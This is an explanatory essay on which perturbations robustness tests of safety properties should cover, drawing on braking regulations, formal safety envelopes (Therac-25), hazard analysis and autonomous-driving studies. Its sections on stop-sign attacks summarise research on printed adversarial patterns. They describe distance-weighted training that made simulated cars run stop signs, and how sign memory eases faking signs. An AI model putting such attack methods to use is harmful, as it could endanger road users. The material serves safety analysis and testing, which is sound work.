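# Which perturbations a safety property must withstand: relevance in robustness testing

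## Safety properties, perturbations and the question of relevance

Robustness testing means changing a system's inputs or surroundings and checking whether the system still behaves as it should. No system passes under every conceivable change, so testers must choose which changes to make, and a pass is evidence of safety only if those changes matter for safety. Safety engineers, security analysts and machine-learning researchers have studied this choice largely separately, and they use the word "robust" to mean different things.

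If a car must brake automatically for pedestrians, which conditions must its safety requirement cover? The car may run into fog on its way to a crossing. A knock in a car park may have tilted its camera by a couple of degrees. Someone may have stuck a printed patch on a wall, with a pattern designed to confuse the car's vision software. Someone with access to the car's computer may alter a few pixels in every frame between the camera and that software. The road may also be flooded.

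### The braking car in law and on the road

United States law already specifies some of the conditions in which a new car's automatic emergency braking must work. The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the system to work at any speed above 10 km/h and below 73 km/h. In the tests, the car must warn its driver and brake without touching a pedestrian mannequin. Testers run the car in daylight of at least 2,000 lux and in darkness of at most 0.2 lux, with the low beams on and separately with the high beams. They do not run it in rain, fog, smoke or ash, or towards a low sun. The track is dry, even and close to level, and every sensor is clean.

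The tests cover darkness but not fog. None takes place between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, a range that includes dusk and most lit streets at night. The test conditions also leave out tilted cameras, patches and altered pixels. Dirt on a camera is irrelevant to one requirement and relevant to another. The car need not stop for the mannequin with mud on its lens, but it must detect that an obstruction has degraded its performance and show the driver a warning. Because a car could pass the braking tests by braking at everything, another test checks that it does not brake hard for a steel plate of the sort that road crews lay over trenches.

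Even the conditions on the list are hard to meet. The rule is due to apply to large manufacturers from September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, proposed delaying it to September 2031. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light.

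A condition that a compliance test leaves out can still matter to the regulator that wrote the test. NHTSA's test for emergency braking omits fog, but in March 2026 the agency stepped up an investigation into how Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, handles poor visibility. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reported that NHTSA had nine incidents on file that might be connected, one of them fatal. The agency was concerned that the software failed to detect when glare, dust or other airborne matter had impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only just before the crash. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* also lists fog. The investigation is now an engineering analysis, which is not a finding of a defect, and Full Self-Driving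 is a different product from emergency braking.

The flood example has also occurred on a real road. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi met a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The software could slow the car for standing water but then let it drive in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), reported that the company had tightened the weather limits on its vehicles while it worked on further software safeguards. A weather limit keeps cars away from floods by narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to operate, but it doesn't make them better at handling floods. No pedestrian was involved, and the harm that NHTSA feared was loss of control.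 A flood therefore bears on two requirements for the braking car, since a wet road lengthens the stopping distance and deep water can cause a loss of steering.

### The basic terms

A *safety property* is a statement that a specified harmful state or event never occurs, or occurs no more often than a stated rate. For example, it might state that a car never strikes a pedestrian, or that it does so at most once in a given number of kilometres. Practitioners mostly have to settle for the second kind. *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on software products that use machine learning (software that learns its behaviour from examples), describes their usual aim as showing an acceptable level of risk, because nobody can guarantee that a nontrivial system is safe.

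A *hazard* is a system state that, together with some conditions in the environment, can lead to harm. The chapter's example is a delivery robot that drives too fast on the pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. If the pavement is empty, no one is harmed. Engineers care about hazards because they can change the robot's state but have very little control over who is on the pavement.

A *perturbation* is any change to a system's inputs, environment, users or internal state relative to a reference condition. For the car, the reference condition might be a clear day, a dry road and a clean, straight camera. Fog, the patch and the flood change the environment, the tilt changes the car itself, and the altered pixels change the software's input. The definition is deliberately broad and includes changes as small as a new air freshener on the mirror. The *perturbation set* of a test or requirement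 is the collection of perturbations it covers.

Finally, a *relevant perturbation* is one that the system must withstand to meet its safety requirement. Relevance does not depend on how the perturbation affects the system. A falling tree may crush the car, but the braking system would not have to survive it under any sensible requirement. Darkness is relevant even for a car that already copes with it perfectly. The definition leaves open the hard question of what makes a perturbation relevant.

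### Safety, reliability and security

A system is reliable if it performs as specified, and engineers often measure this by the mean time between failures. A reliable system can still be unsafe, as *Safety* shows with an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson. A tank holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it is less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A tank with thinner walls and a valve that releases gas in time is less reliable as a vessel but safer for people nearby.

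Accidents also happen when every part works to specification, because parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, the specification rests on a wrong assumption, or people use the system outside the conditions it was specified for. If a car's braking system passes every run on a dry track and the car then hits someone in fog, the braking system has been reliable throughout. The chapter also counts robustness under reliability rather than safety. It defines robustness as a model giving the same prediction for all inputs close to a given one. Under that definition the classification is fair, because a model can give the same wrong prediction for all those inputs, and a well-designed system can tolerate a wrong prediction. The classification is less obviously fair if robustness means that the absence of harm must hold steady.

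Security is resistance to attackers. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the contents. Bob recomputes the number, and if it doesn't match, he knows something went wrong. A checksum is useless against an attacker, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect tampering, Alice needs a message authentication code, which nobody can compute without the secret key she shares with Bob.

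A garbled message and a forged one could be identical, bit for bit, but which defence works depends on how the message was changed. This is awkward for robustness testing, because a list of altered messages or camera images does not record who or what altered them.

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. On this view, a car may be safe in normal conditions and still be open to remote hacking. They also grant that the two fields overlap, as when an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and causes a crash. The definition of a safety property given above does not mention intent, so hitting a pedestrian counts as harm even if an attacker caused it with a printed patch. Attacks can therefore be relevant perturbations for a safety property, though some security failures, such as the theft of the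 manufacturer's software, need not harm anyone on the road.

### A four-part definition of robustness

Machine-learning researchers have used the word "robust" loosely. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers in *A.I. Robustness* and called the notion "ill-defined". The general definition they found in the literature requires a model's performance to be insensitive to errors in the model's parameters, which does not obviously cover external conditions such as fog.

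A more careful proposal comes from two philosophers of science at Tübingen. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, begin with ordinary speech, in which people call a coffee machine robust and do not add to what. They make robustness a relation with four parts, and they mean it to cover the whole of machine learning (whether it succeeds in unifying the field is a separate dispute). Here are the parts, filled in for the braking car at night:

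| Part | Meaning | The braking car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target, T | what should stay stable | speed at which the car hits the mannequin (0 if it stops in time) |
| Modifier, M | what changes | light falling on the road |
| Domain, D | the changes that count | 0.2 lux or less |
| Tolerance, α | the largest acceptable change in the target | 0 km/h |

In symbols, T is robust to M if

for all m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

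where d measures the distance between two values of the target. The term do(M = m) comes from the mathematics of causation. It stands for setting the modifier to the value m by intervention, as opposed to waiting until it happens to take that value. The difference is a practical one. Fewer people are out walking at night, so a low count of night-time collisions may reflect empty pavements and say little about the car. A tester who dims the light and leaves the mannequin where it was gets rid of that doubt. Nobody has to carry out all the interventions, either: for the car to be robust it is enough that the target *would* stay stable if somebody did.

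Suppose the car stops short of the mannequin in daylight, so that T = 0, and hits it at 12 km/h when the light falls to 0.1 lux. The distance is 12 and the tolerance is 0, so the car is not robust to darkness. One such failure is enough, because the condition must hold for every m in the domain. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, in which the analyst weights each state by its likelihood and a rare bad case hardly changes the result. Their definition treats all states in the domain equally, however rare, so the result depends heavily on which states the domain includes. An engineer whose safety property is a rate can reduce the influence of rare cases by using collisions per million kilometres as the target and the mix of weather over a year as the modifier. A rare fog then affects the result only in proportion to how often it occurs.

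Using the formula to assess safety is a problem because it measures change rather than harm. A car that hits the mannequin at 30 km/h both by day and by night has a distance of 0 and counts as perfectly robust. A car that hits it at 30 km/h by day but stops in time at night counts as not robust at all. Freiesleben and Grote are aware of the first problem. They describe robustness as relative to the model's initial state, and think it worth analysing only in a model that already does well under its ordinary conditions. For the braking car, an easy fix is to take "no contact" as the reference value, whatever the car does by day.

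The choice of domain is harder to fix. The definition requires the target to stay stable under "relevant interventions", as the domain specifies them, and Freiesleben and Grote leave the domain "up to the user". They suggest that the user ask what modification might occur, and what is the worst case for which somebody needs a guarantee. These questions can have different answers. Few cars will ever encounter a patch designed against their own software, but it may be the worst hazard for a car that does. The only domain they more or less rule out is one that includes everything, since every model's performance drops under some conditions. They also observe that the right domain depends on the job. Attacks may be pivotal for a self-driving car but of no interest to an epidemiologist modelling the spread of a virus, who has more reason to worry that people will change their behaviour in response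 to the forecast.

The definition is meant as a common language, so none of this is a fault in it. But the car must withstand the patch if and only if D includes the patch, and the formula alone does not determine what D includes.

*Safety* also asks "Robust against what?" and gives at least a partial answer. The chapter suggests that the changes that usually matter for safety are those that occur at random or from causes that engineers anticipate, such as poor light, rain on the lens, or a tilted sign or sensor. This criterion would include the fog and the tilted camera and leave the patch to security. Its weakness is the word "anticipate", because engineers can list a perturbation by name and still have the wrong range for it. Waymo's software did slow down for standing water, so presumably somebody there had thought of it, but the recall exposed the particular case of impassable water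 on a faster road.

People fill in the four parts differently for different purposes, which produces at least three kinds of robustness. *Adversarial robustness* is the ability to withstand the worst perturbation that someone or something can select from a set, as the designer of the printed patch tries to do. *Distributional robustness* is the ability to withstand conditions that differ in frequency or kind from those in training or testing, as when a car developed in a desert city is used in a foggy port. *Specification-relevant robustness* is continued satisfaction of the safety property under perturbation, whether or not individual outputs change. A car that slows to walking pace in fog may therefore behave very differently from usual and still be robust in this sense.

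## Robustness of a safety property and robustness of an output

Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of a system from a mathematical model of it, have given specification-relevant robustness an exact definition.

### The safety envelope

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) starts with a controller C, an environment E and a safety property P. The controller is the system that engineers design, and the environment is whatever the controller has to deal with, such as a nurse at a keyboard. Each model has a finite number of states, joined by transitions that show which action leads from one state to another. Ordinary verification checks that C, running in E, never violates P. The check covers every sequence of actions that E allows and no others. If E describes a nurse who always picks a treatment and then presses "enter",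 the check does not cover a nurse who changes her mind.

A deviation d is a set of extra transitions. If R is the set of transitions in E, the deviated environment E_d has the transitions R ∪ d and is otherwise the same as E. The controller is robust to d if

E_d / C ⊨ P

In words, P still holds when C runs in the deviated environment. Only added transitions matter, because removing a transition leaves the environment with a subset of its original behaviors, and the system was already safe under all of those.

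The robustness of C, written Δ, is the set of the largest deviations to which C is robust. Meira-Góes and colleagues also call it the safety envelope. Listing only the largest is enough because any part of a harmless deviation is also harmless. The set may contain several deviations, since two can each be harmless alone but cause harm together. For example, a hospital ventilator with a battery may withstand a power cut, or a flat battery while it is plugged in, but not both at once.

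Trying every deviation is impractical because n possible extra transitions make 2ⁿ deviations. Meira-Góes and colleagues instead add every possible transition to the environment at once, then look for ways to remove some so that the combined system can never reach a violation. Each solution leaves one safe deviation, and the largest of these make up Δ. Their biggest example, a pain-relief pump whose controller has 105 states, took about two seconds on a laptop.

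Many possible deviations make no physical sense, so the definition includes a constraint, P_env, that every deviated environment must satisfy. P_env excludes deviations that are physically infeasible or that do not interest the analyst. Whether a nurse can press a key that the keyboard lacks is a question of fact, but whether to consider a nurse who fires the beam twice depends on the purpose of the analysis. P_env combines both kinds of exclusion in one formula, so it includes the judgement of relevance, much as the domain does in Freiesleben and Grote's definition.

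The pain-relief pump shows how much can depend on this judgement. The safety property is that the pump gives no medicine after a power failure. In the assumed workflow, a nurse plugs the pump in, programs it, treats the patient, switches it off and then unplugs it. The pump is safe under this workflow and withstands four extra actions, such as switching it off early, but it does not withstand any deviation in which someone unplugs it unexpectedly. If the analysts had written "nobody pulls the plug" into P_env, they would have computed the same envelope and seen no sign of the pump's weakness.

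### Therac-25 and Therac-20

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. It could treat with electrons or with X-rays. The X-ray beam was so concentrated that a component called the flattener had to be in its path. A turntable moved the flattener into place for X-rays and a different component, the spreader, for electrons. Meira-Góes and colleagues modelled the machine as a terminal, a beam and a turntable, with this safety property:

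G (XFIRED → FLATMODE)

G means "always", so the formula requires that whenever the machine has just fired an X-ray, the turntable is in the flattener position.

In the assumed workflow, the nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. Both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, satisfy the property under this workflow, so ordinary verification passes both, even though the Therac-20 had no record of deaths and injuries like the Therac-25's.

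The Therac-20 and Therac-25 have different envelopes. Both withstand a nurse who presses "enter" repeatedly, but only the Therac-20 withstands a nurse who corrects a mistaken "e" by pressing "up" and typing "x". On the Therac-25, this correction triggers the bug that caused real overdoses, a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. The beam switches to X-ray mode while the turntable is still moving. If the nurse presses "enter" and "b" before the flattener arrives, the patient receives an unflattened X-ray beam.

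The Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that kept the beam from switching to X-ray mode until the flattener was in place. The makers of the Therac-25 left them out because of the cost. Meira-Góes and colleagues closed this gap in their model by changing the terminal's software to ignore all keystrokes from the "beam ready" message until the turntable had finished moving. They call one controller at least as robust as a second if every deviation in the second's envelope fits inside some deviation in the first's. By this test, the repaired Therac-25 is strictly more robust than the original and exactly as robust as the Therac-20.

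"Exactly as robust" here covers slips by the nurse but not faults in the machine's own software, because deviations are changes to the environment. If the repaired terminal had another bug, an independent hardware interlock could still stop the beam, but the software fix might fail along with the rest of the program. The researchers also built their model from a published account of the accidents, so they knew what they were looking for. Their result shows that the method can expose this kind of fault in a small model, but not that it would have found the fault before the accidents.

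Writing P_env is hard because it requires expressing physical laws and design intent in formal logic. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, used large language models for part of this work. They gave Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a formal model of each system, a plain-language description and a list of physical laws, and asked for every extra transition that could represent a realistic fault. A conventional program then computed the envelope over the listed transitions. For the Therac-25, GPT-5.2 proposed 9 of the 64 possible transitions, and the computation again found the known weakness, with the machine withstanding repeated presses of "enter" but not a second choice of mode.

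When the researchers checked the lists by hand, they judged 6 of GPT-5.2's 9 transitions feasible, and 8 of Sonnet 4.5's 21. An infeasible entry mostly wastes effort, but a missing entry is more serious because the guarantee covers only the transitions on the list. In another case, a protocol for sending messages over an unreliable channel, the researchers accepted 10 transitions from GPT-5.2 and 60 from Sonnet 4.5, with only 5 in common. GPT-5.2 had therefore missed at least 55 transitions that they considered feasible. Sonnet 4.5 missed fewer, but its list had 168 entries, and the program had not finished with it after 24 hours.

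### What a system withstands and what it must withstand

Δ describes which deviations a machine withstands, given a model of its surroundings, but not which ones it should withstand. A requirement is a separate list of deviations, and the machine meets it if every deviation on the list is contained in some member of Δ. Meira-Góes and colleagues allow for such a list when they suggest that a designer could start from a desired level of robustness and construct a controller to match, but their theory takes that level as an input and offers no way to choose it.

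A large envelope is not enough if it leaves out a deviation on the list. The Therac-25 withstood repeated stray presses of "enter", but it also had to withstand a nurse correcting a typing mistake, and it did not. A tiny envelope may be tolerable when a violation does little harm. Meira-Góes and colleagues also modelled the fare gates that accept London's Oyster card. The property was that no passenger taps in with one card and out with another, which leaves an incomplete journey. The gates satisfied it as long as passengers behaved as assumed, but withstood no deviation. A transport operator might well want to fix this, but presumably the result is a wrong fare and nobody gets hurt.

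So a strictly more robust machine is safer only if the extra deviations include some that matter. For the Therac-20 they did.

### Stable outputs and safe outcomes

*A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment* (Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, 2023) defines robustness as a program's ability to tolerate changes in its environment while preserving its original behaviour. It represents behaviour as a sequence of probability distributions, one for each time step, and measures how much the sequence changes when conditions change. If a gust of wind hits a drone, the paper calls the drone's program adaptable if the drone returns to its path within a given time, and reliable if the drone barely leaves the path.

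Neither term implies that the drone hits nobody. A drone half a metre off course beside a crowd may do more harm than one ten metres off course over an empty field. Castiglioni and colleagues allow a penalty function that compares situations only by the program's objectives, so an engineer can narrow the difference from a safety property by choosing the measure well. If the penalty measured harm, a small distance would mean little extra harm.

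Researchers usually define the robustness of a classifier, software that assigns each input to a category, by its output. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) expresses several versions of robustness in formal logic, with pedestrian detection as the running example. Its formulas compare the classifier's answer with the correct one, and the paper explicitly leaves the specification of the whole system out of scope. That limit is reasonable for a theory of classifiers, but whether a pedestrian is hurt depends on the whole car, and the detector is only one part of it.

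A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). After the detector finds a pedestrian, 0.5 seconds pass before the brakes act, and then the car slows at 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m

The pedestrian is standing in the lane and comes into view at 50 m. The camera takes its first frame at that moment and then 10 frames a second, so the car moves 1.5 m between frames. We assume for now that one detection is enough to start the brakes.

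If the detector misses the first 15 frames and finds the pedestrian in the next, the car is 50 − 15 × 1.5 = 27.5 m away and stops with 1.25 m to spare. If the detector misses one more frame, the car is 26 m away, 0.25 m too close to stop in time, and hits the pedestrian at about 6 km/h.

The detector can also work perfectly while the car fails. Suppose that ice reduces the braking to 2.5 m/s². The car now needs 7.5 + 15² / (2 × 2.5) = 52.5 m, which is more than it has, even if the detector finds the pedestrian in every frame. All four combinations of output and outcome are therefore possible:

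| | Property kept: the car stops in time | Property violated: the car hits the pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Output stable** | Clouds cover the sun; the detector finds the pedestrian in every frame | Ice covers the road; the detector finds the pedestrian in every frame, but the car needs 52.5 m |
| **Output unstable** | Glare hides the pedestrian for 15 frames | Glare hides the pedestrian for 16 frames |

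A tester who examined only the detector would pass both cases in the top row and fail both in the bottom row, and so would misjudge the car's safety in two of the four cases.

Real driving software rarely brakes because of a detection in a single frame. A tracker usually sits between the detector and the brakes. It starts to follow an object only after the detector has found it in H frames in a row, and drops the object only after R frames in a row without detecting it. In Apollo, Baidu's driving system, H is 4 and R is 6, according to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). If the car in the example had a tracker with these settings, it could miss at most the first 12 frames and still brake in time, because it needs four detections in a row by the time it is 27.5 m away.

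With a tracker, the share of missed frames is a poor guide to safety. The camera takes 16 frames between 50 m and 27.5 m. If the detector misses the first 12, or 75%, the car still stops because the last four detections are in a row. A detector that misses every fourth frame misses only 25%, but the car never brakes because there are never four detections in a row.

### Attacks on stop signs in simulation

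Wang and colleagues tested this gap between detector and car on three published attacks, each using a printed pattern on a stop sign meant to hide it from the detector. They paired the attacks with four detectors, in five combinations. They printed the signs at full size, set them up at the roadside and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m. From the video they calculated how often each detector missed the sign at each distance. They then dropped detections at the same rates in a driving simulator, where a complete driving system with a tracker, a planner and a controller drove the car towards the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each setting.

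Measured on the detector alone, four of the five attacks had success rates between 41.0% and 71.2%, and the fifth had a rate of 5.2%. In the simulator, none of the five made the car run the stop sign at any speed at which it reliably stopped for a clean sign.

Distance explains the result. The 71.2% is an average over nine stretches of road. In the five stretches beyond 20 m, the attack was counted as successful almost every time, but the detector could not detect a clean sign there either. Over the four nearer stretches, the average falls to about 35%. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. Another attack hid the sign from far away, but a car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to brake, and in the 5 m before the braking point the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

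This is reassuring only until an attacker does the same analysis. The earlier attacks used patterns trained to work equally well at all apparent sizes of the sign. But a sign of width L at distance D appears in the camera with size s = Lf / D, where f is the focal length, and for a car at constant speed the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². Most frames therefore show a small, distant sign. Wang and colleagues trained new patterns with this weighting and concentrated on distances between the point where the detector can first make out the sign and the last point where the car can still stop.

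The new patterns caused violations in around 70% of runs on average. With one detector at 35 mph, the system's violation rate rose from 0% to 100%, while the patterns' success rate against the detector rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%.

The original result of zero violations was also less general than it looks. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², a car has to react further from the sign, where the old attacks were stronger. With the same sign and detector, one of these attacks then made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of another driving system. Results were worse for pedestrians than for stop signs. An existing attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt to hide its wearer led to collisions in about 47% of runs, without any redesign. This work therefore does not show that attacks on detectors are irrelevant to the safety of cars.

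The simulation is also uncertain because it dropped frames at random, though it kept the rate of missed frames at each distance. If each frame has a 60% chance of being missed, independently of the others, a given run of six frames will all be missed only about 5% of the time. Real misses may cluster, for example when light falls on the sign at a bad angle for half a second. Clustered misses would make a tracker fail much more often at the same average miss rate.

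### Attacks on commercial cars

After the simulator work, much the same team tested four commercial car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They could not inspect the cars' software, so they designed their patterns against publicly available detectors and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars. They ran the tests in sunshine on the roof of a car park, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to its driver when it should have.

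The researchers tried 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, three times each. In 28 of them the attack never worked. In the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, it worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. The published figures greatly overstated the risk for most of these cars but understated it for the one vulnerable model.

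Part of the explanation may be a design feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization, which keeps a detected sign in the car's memory until the car has passed the sign's location. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there.

This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let an attack succeed in each stretch with probability x, independently of the others. To hide a sign, the attacker must succeed in every stretch, and to make a false one appear, a single success is enough:

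hiding: xᵐ  appearing: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With m = 5, an attack that fools the detector in half of the stretches (x = 0.5) succeeds about 3% of the time at hiding and about 97% of the time at faking. Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of these formulas to recalculate the success rates of three hiding attacks, this time assuming that the attacker knew the detector. The rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 47.5% to 5.2% and from 87.1% to 45.1%.

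Whether the memory makes the car safer depends on the safety property. The memory makes "the car never misses a stop sign" easier to satisfy and "the car never brakes hard without cause" harder. The steel-plate test for emergency braking checks something like the second property. A single robustness score for the detector would not show this trade-off.

The low success rate on real cars may also be partly due to the low speed of the tests, which the car park limited to 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m, against less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. Suppose the car memorises a sign in one second and the attack succeeds in 90% of one-second stretches. By the formula above, the attack hides the sign in about 10% of approaches at 5 mph and about 66% at 30 mph. The slow tests therefore gave the cars many more chances to recognise the sign than they would have on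 a road. The researchers also measured only the dashboard display, and did not test whether any car would have driven through a junction.

However, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition under real driving conditions. This result concerned only one system, so it is consistent with the later finding that a few cars are very vulnerable and most resist the known attacks. Neither result supports a general rule for converting a detector's error rate into a risk on the road.

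### Scoring a detector by its effect on the planner

Testing every detector in a whole car would be slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to weight each detector's errors by their consequences for driving. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposed scoring a detector by its influence on the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. In outline, the planner runs once with the true positions of all objects and once with the objects the detector reports, and the score reflects how much the plan changes. Missing a parked car on the far side of a wall doesn't change the plan, while missing a pedestrian in the lane changes it a lot. A conventional metric might count each error as one missed object.

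To check whether the scores made sense, non-experts judged the quality of different detection results for the same scene. They agreed with the new metric significantly more often than with existing ones. This is evidence that the metric captures something people care about, but only indirect evidence about accidents.

A score of this kind applies to only one planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes a related metric, warns that results may change with the planner and are comparable only within the same planner. It also says that engineers should verify the planner thoroughly before they rely on it. This verification is essential because a planner that ignores pedestrians would produce the same plan whether or not the detector found them, so a detector that missed every pedestrian would get a perfect score.

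Planner-centred metrics also measure change between plans, and a different plan may be just as safe. If a false detection makes the car move over by 30 cm on an empty road, the plan changes but nobody is at risk. These metrics are closer to the safety property than a count of missed objects is, but they don't check whether it holds.

### Satisfying the wrong property

Checking the property directly also has a weakness, because the property may be wrong. A Therac-25 with a broken beam could not treat anyone, but it would satisfy the safety property under every deviation by the nurse because it would never fire an X-ray without the flattener. A more realistic example is a machine that fires electrons while the flattener is in the way. It satisfies the property, which covers only X-rays, but the patient may receive too small a dose to treat the disease. Meira-Góes and colleagues mention this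 possibility and suggest a stronger property that also requires the spreader to be in place for electrons.

If a property holds under a deviation, any weaker property that it implies also holds. Weakening P therefore never shrinks the envelope and may enlarge it, and a property that is always true has the largest possible envelope. This means an engineer could get an impressive robustness result by choosing a weaker property.

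Comparing envelopes for several properties is a partial check. Meira-Góes and colleagues tried this on a model of a voting machine, based on a real election fraud in the United States. Some voters left the booth before confirming their choice, and a corrupt official changed it. The researchers compared a strict property, that the official can never select, vote or confirm, with a weaker one, that the official can never confirm. They expected the weaker property to hold under more deviations, but the envelopes were identical. An official who could confirm a vote could also select and vote, because the machine had no further safeguard. They suggested asking for the password again at the confirmation step. The comparison helped because both properties concerned the right harm, but it would not have revealed a harm that neither covered.

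Safety engineers would answer that P was badly chosen and should come from a hazard analysis, which starts with the possible harms and works back to the system states that could lead to them. For the Therac-25, an analyst who started with "the patient receives the wrong dose" would arrive at the rules about both electrons and X-rays. Hazard analysis could still miss the rule about electrons if the analyst started with "the patient receives an overdose". The analyst could then correctly prove that the machine satisfies this narrower property under every deviation on the list.

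## How safety engineers decide what a system must withstand

Hazard analysis starts from harms because there are far too many possible inputs to check each one. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues calculate in *CV-HAZOP* that the number of different 640 by 480 pixel images a small camera could produce has about 740,000 digits. Engineers therefore work back from a harm to the hazards that could lead to it, and then ask what could cause each hazard.

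For the braking car, one harm is an injured pedestrian, and the corresponding hazard is that the car keeps its speed with someone in its path. Another harm is injury to people in the car behind, and its hazard is hard braking for no reason. Analysts need to list both hazards from the start, because a measure against one can make the other worse.

### Finding causes

People listing dangers tend to write down the ones they have already encountered. HAZOP, or hazard and operability analysis, is a method from the chemical industry for finding others. The analysts model the system, divide it into parts and list the parameters that describe each part. They then pair every parameter with each of a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" or "reverse", and ask what the pair could mean and what would follow from it.

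Zendel and colleagues adapted the method to computer vision. Their model follows the light from its source through the air to an object, into the camera and on to the software. Here are five of their guide words with an example of each from the paper, and a possible meaning for the braking car:

| Guide word | Example in CV-HAZOP | For the braking car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | A surface reflects no light at all | A pedestrian wears black at night |
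| Part of | One object hides part of another | A parked van hides a child up to the shoulders |
| Where else | Light reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction | A shop window reflects the low sun into the lens |
| Faster | An object moves faster than expected | A child runs into the road |
| Temporal periodic | Light flickers at 50 Hz | Street lamps flicker out of step with the camera |

The full analysis had 52 parameters and 17 guide words, which gives 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers worked through each part of the model, and the analysis took a year. They ended up with 947 meaningful entries, because some combinations had no meaning and others had several. For example, the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* contains two entries for "more" light sources than expected. The whole image may be overexposed, or there may be too few shadows, which can cause errors in software that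 relies on them.

Zendel and colleagues call these entries "visual hazards", meaning circumstances in which the system loses information. In the terms defined earlier, they are perturbations, and whether one leads to a hazard depends on the system. Because the checklist is generic, its users first write down what their system is for and where it will work, then drop the entries that don't apply. For example, flickering lamps matter for a car on a lit street but not for a drone that flies only by day.

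Some evidence suggests that the entries identify real difficulties. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) applied a checklist of this kind to five collections of test images and ran nine programs that estimate depth from pairs of pictures. The frames with listed hazards tended to be the difficult ones, though this can't show that the list is complete. By 2023, when *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) appeared, the checklist had grown to more than 1,000 entries, so a year of expert work had evidently not covered every hazard.

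HAZOP goes through a system part by part, so it can easily miss accidents in which every part does its job. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed, looks at commands instead. The analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what and which information comes back. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe: the controller might fail to give it, give it when it should not, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or keep it up too long. The Therac-25's "fire" command, for example, came too early, before the flattener was in place.

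Suppose the braking car's software releases the brakes whenever the driver presses the accelerator, so that the driver can always override it. A startled driver may hit the wrong pedal, and the software then stops braking too soon, even though every component works as specified. Analyzing the camera would never reveal this problem. After an STPA, engineers would add a sudden press of the accelerator during braking to their list of tests.

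### Stating the operational design domain

A list of causes has no natural end, so engineers also write down where the system is meant to work. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses the result as a contract. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

where M(i) is the system's output, A states the assumptions about the operating domain, and G states what the system guarantees. If the assumptions are false for some input, the contract holds whatever the system does. Whoever writes A therefore decides which perturbations are relevant, much as the author of P_env did for the pain-relief pump.

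Engineers need to define the guarantee as carefully as the assumptions. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. Burton recommends that engineers state what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden a pedestrian can be before the system is no longer required to detect them, and how many times in a row it can miss one before the car does something unsafe.

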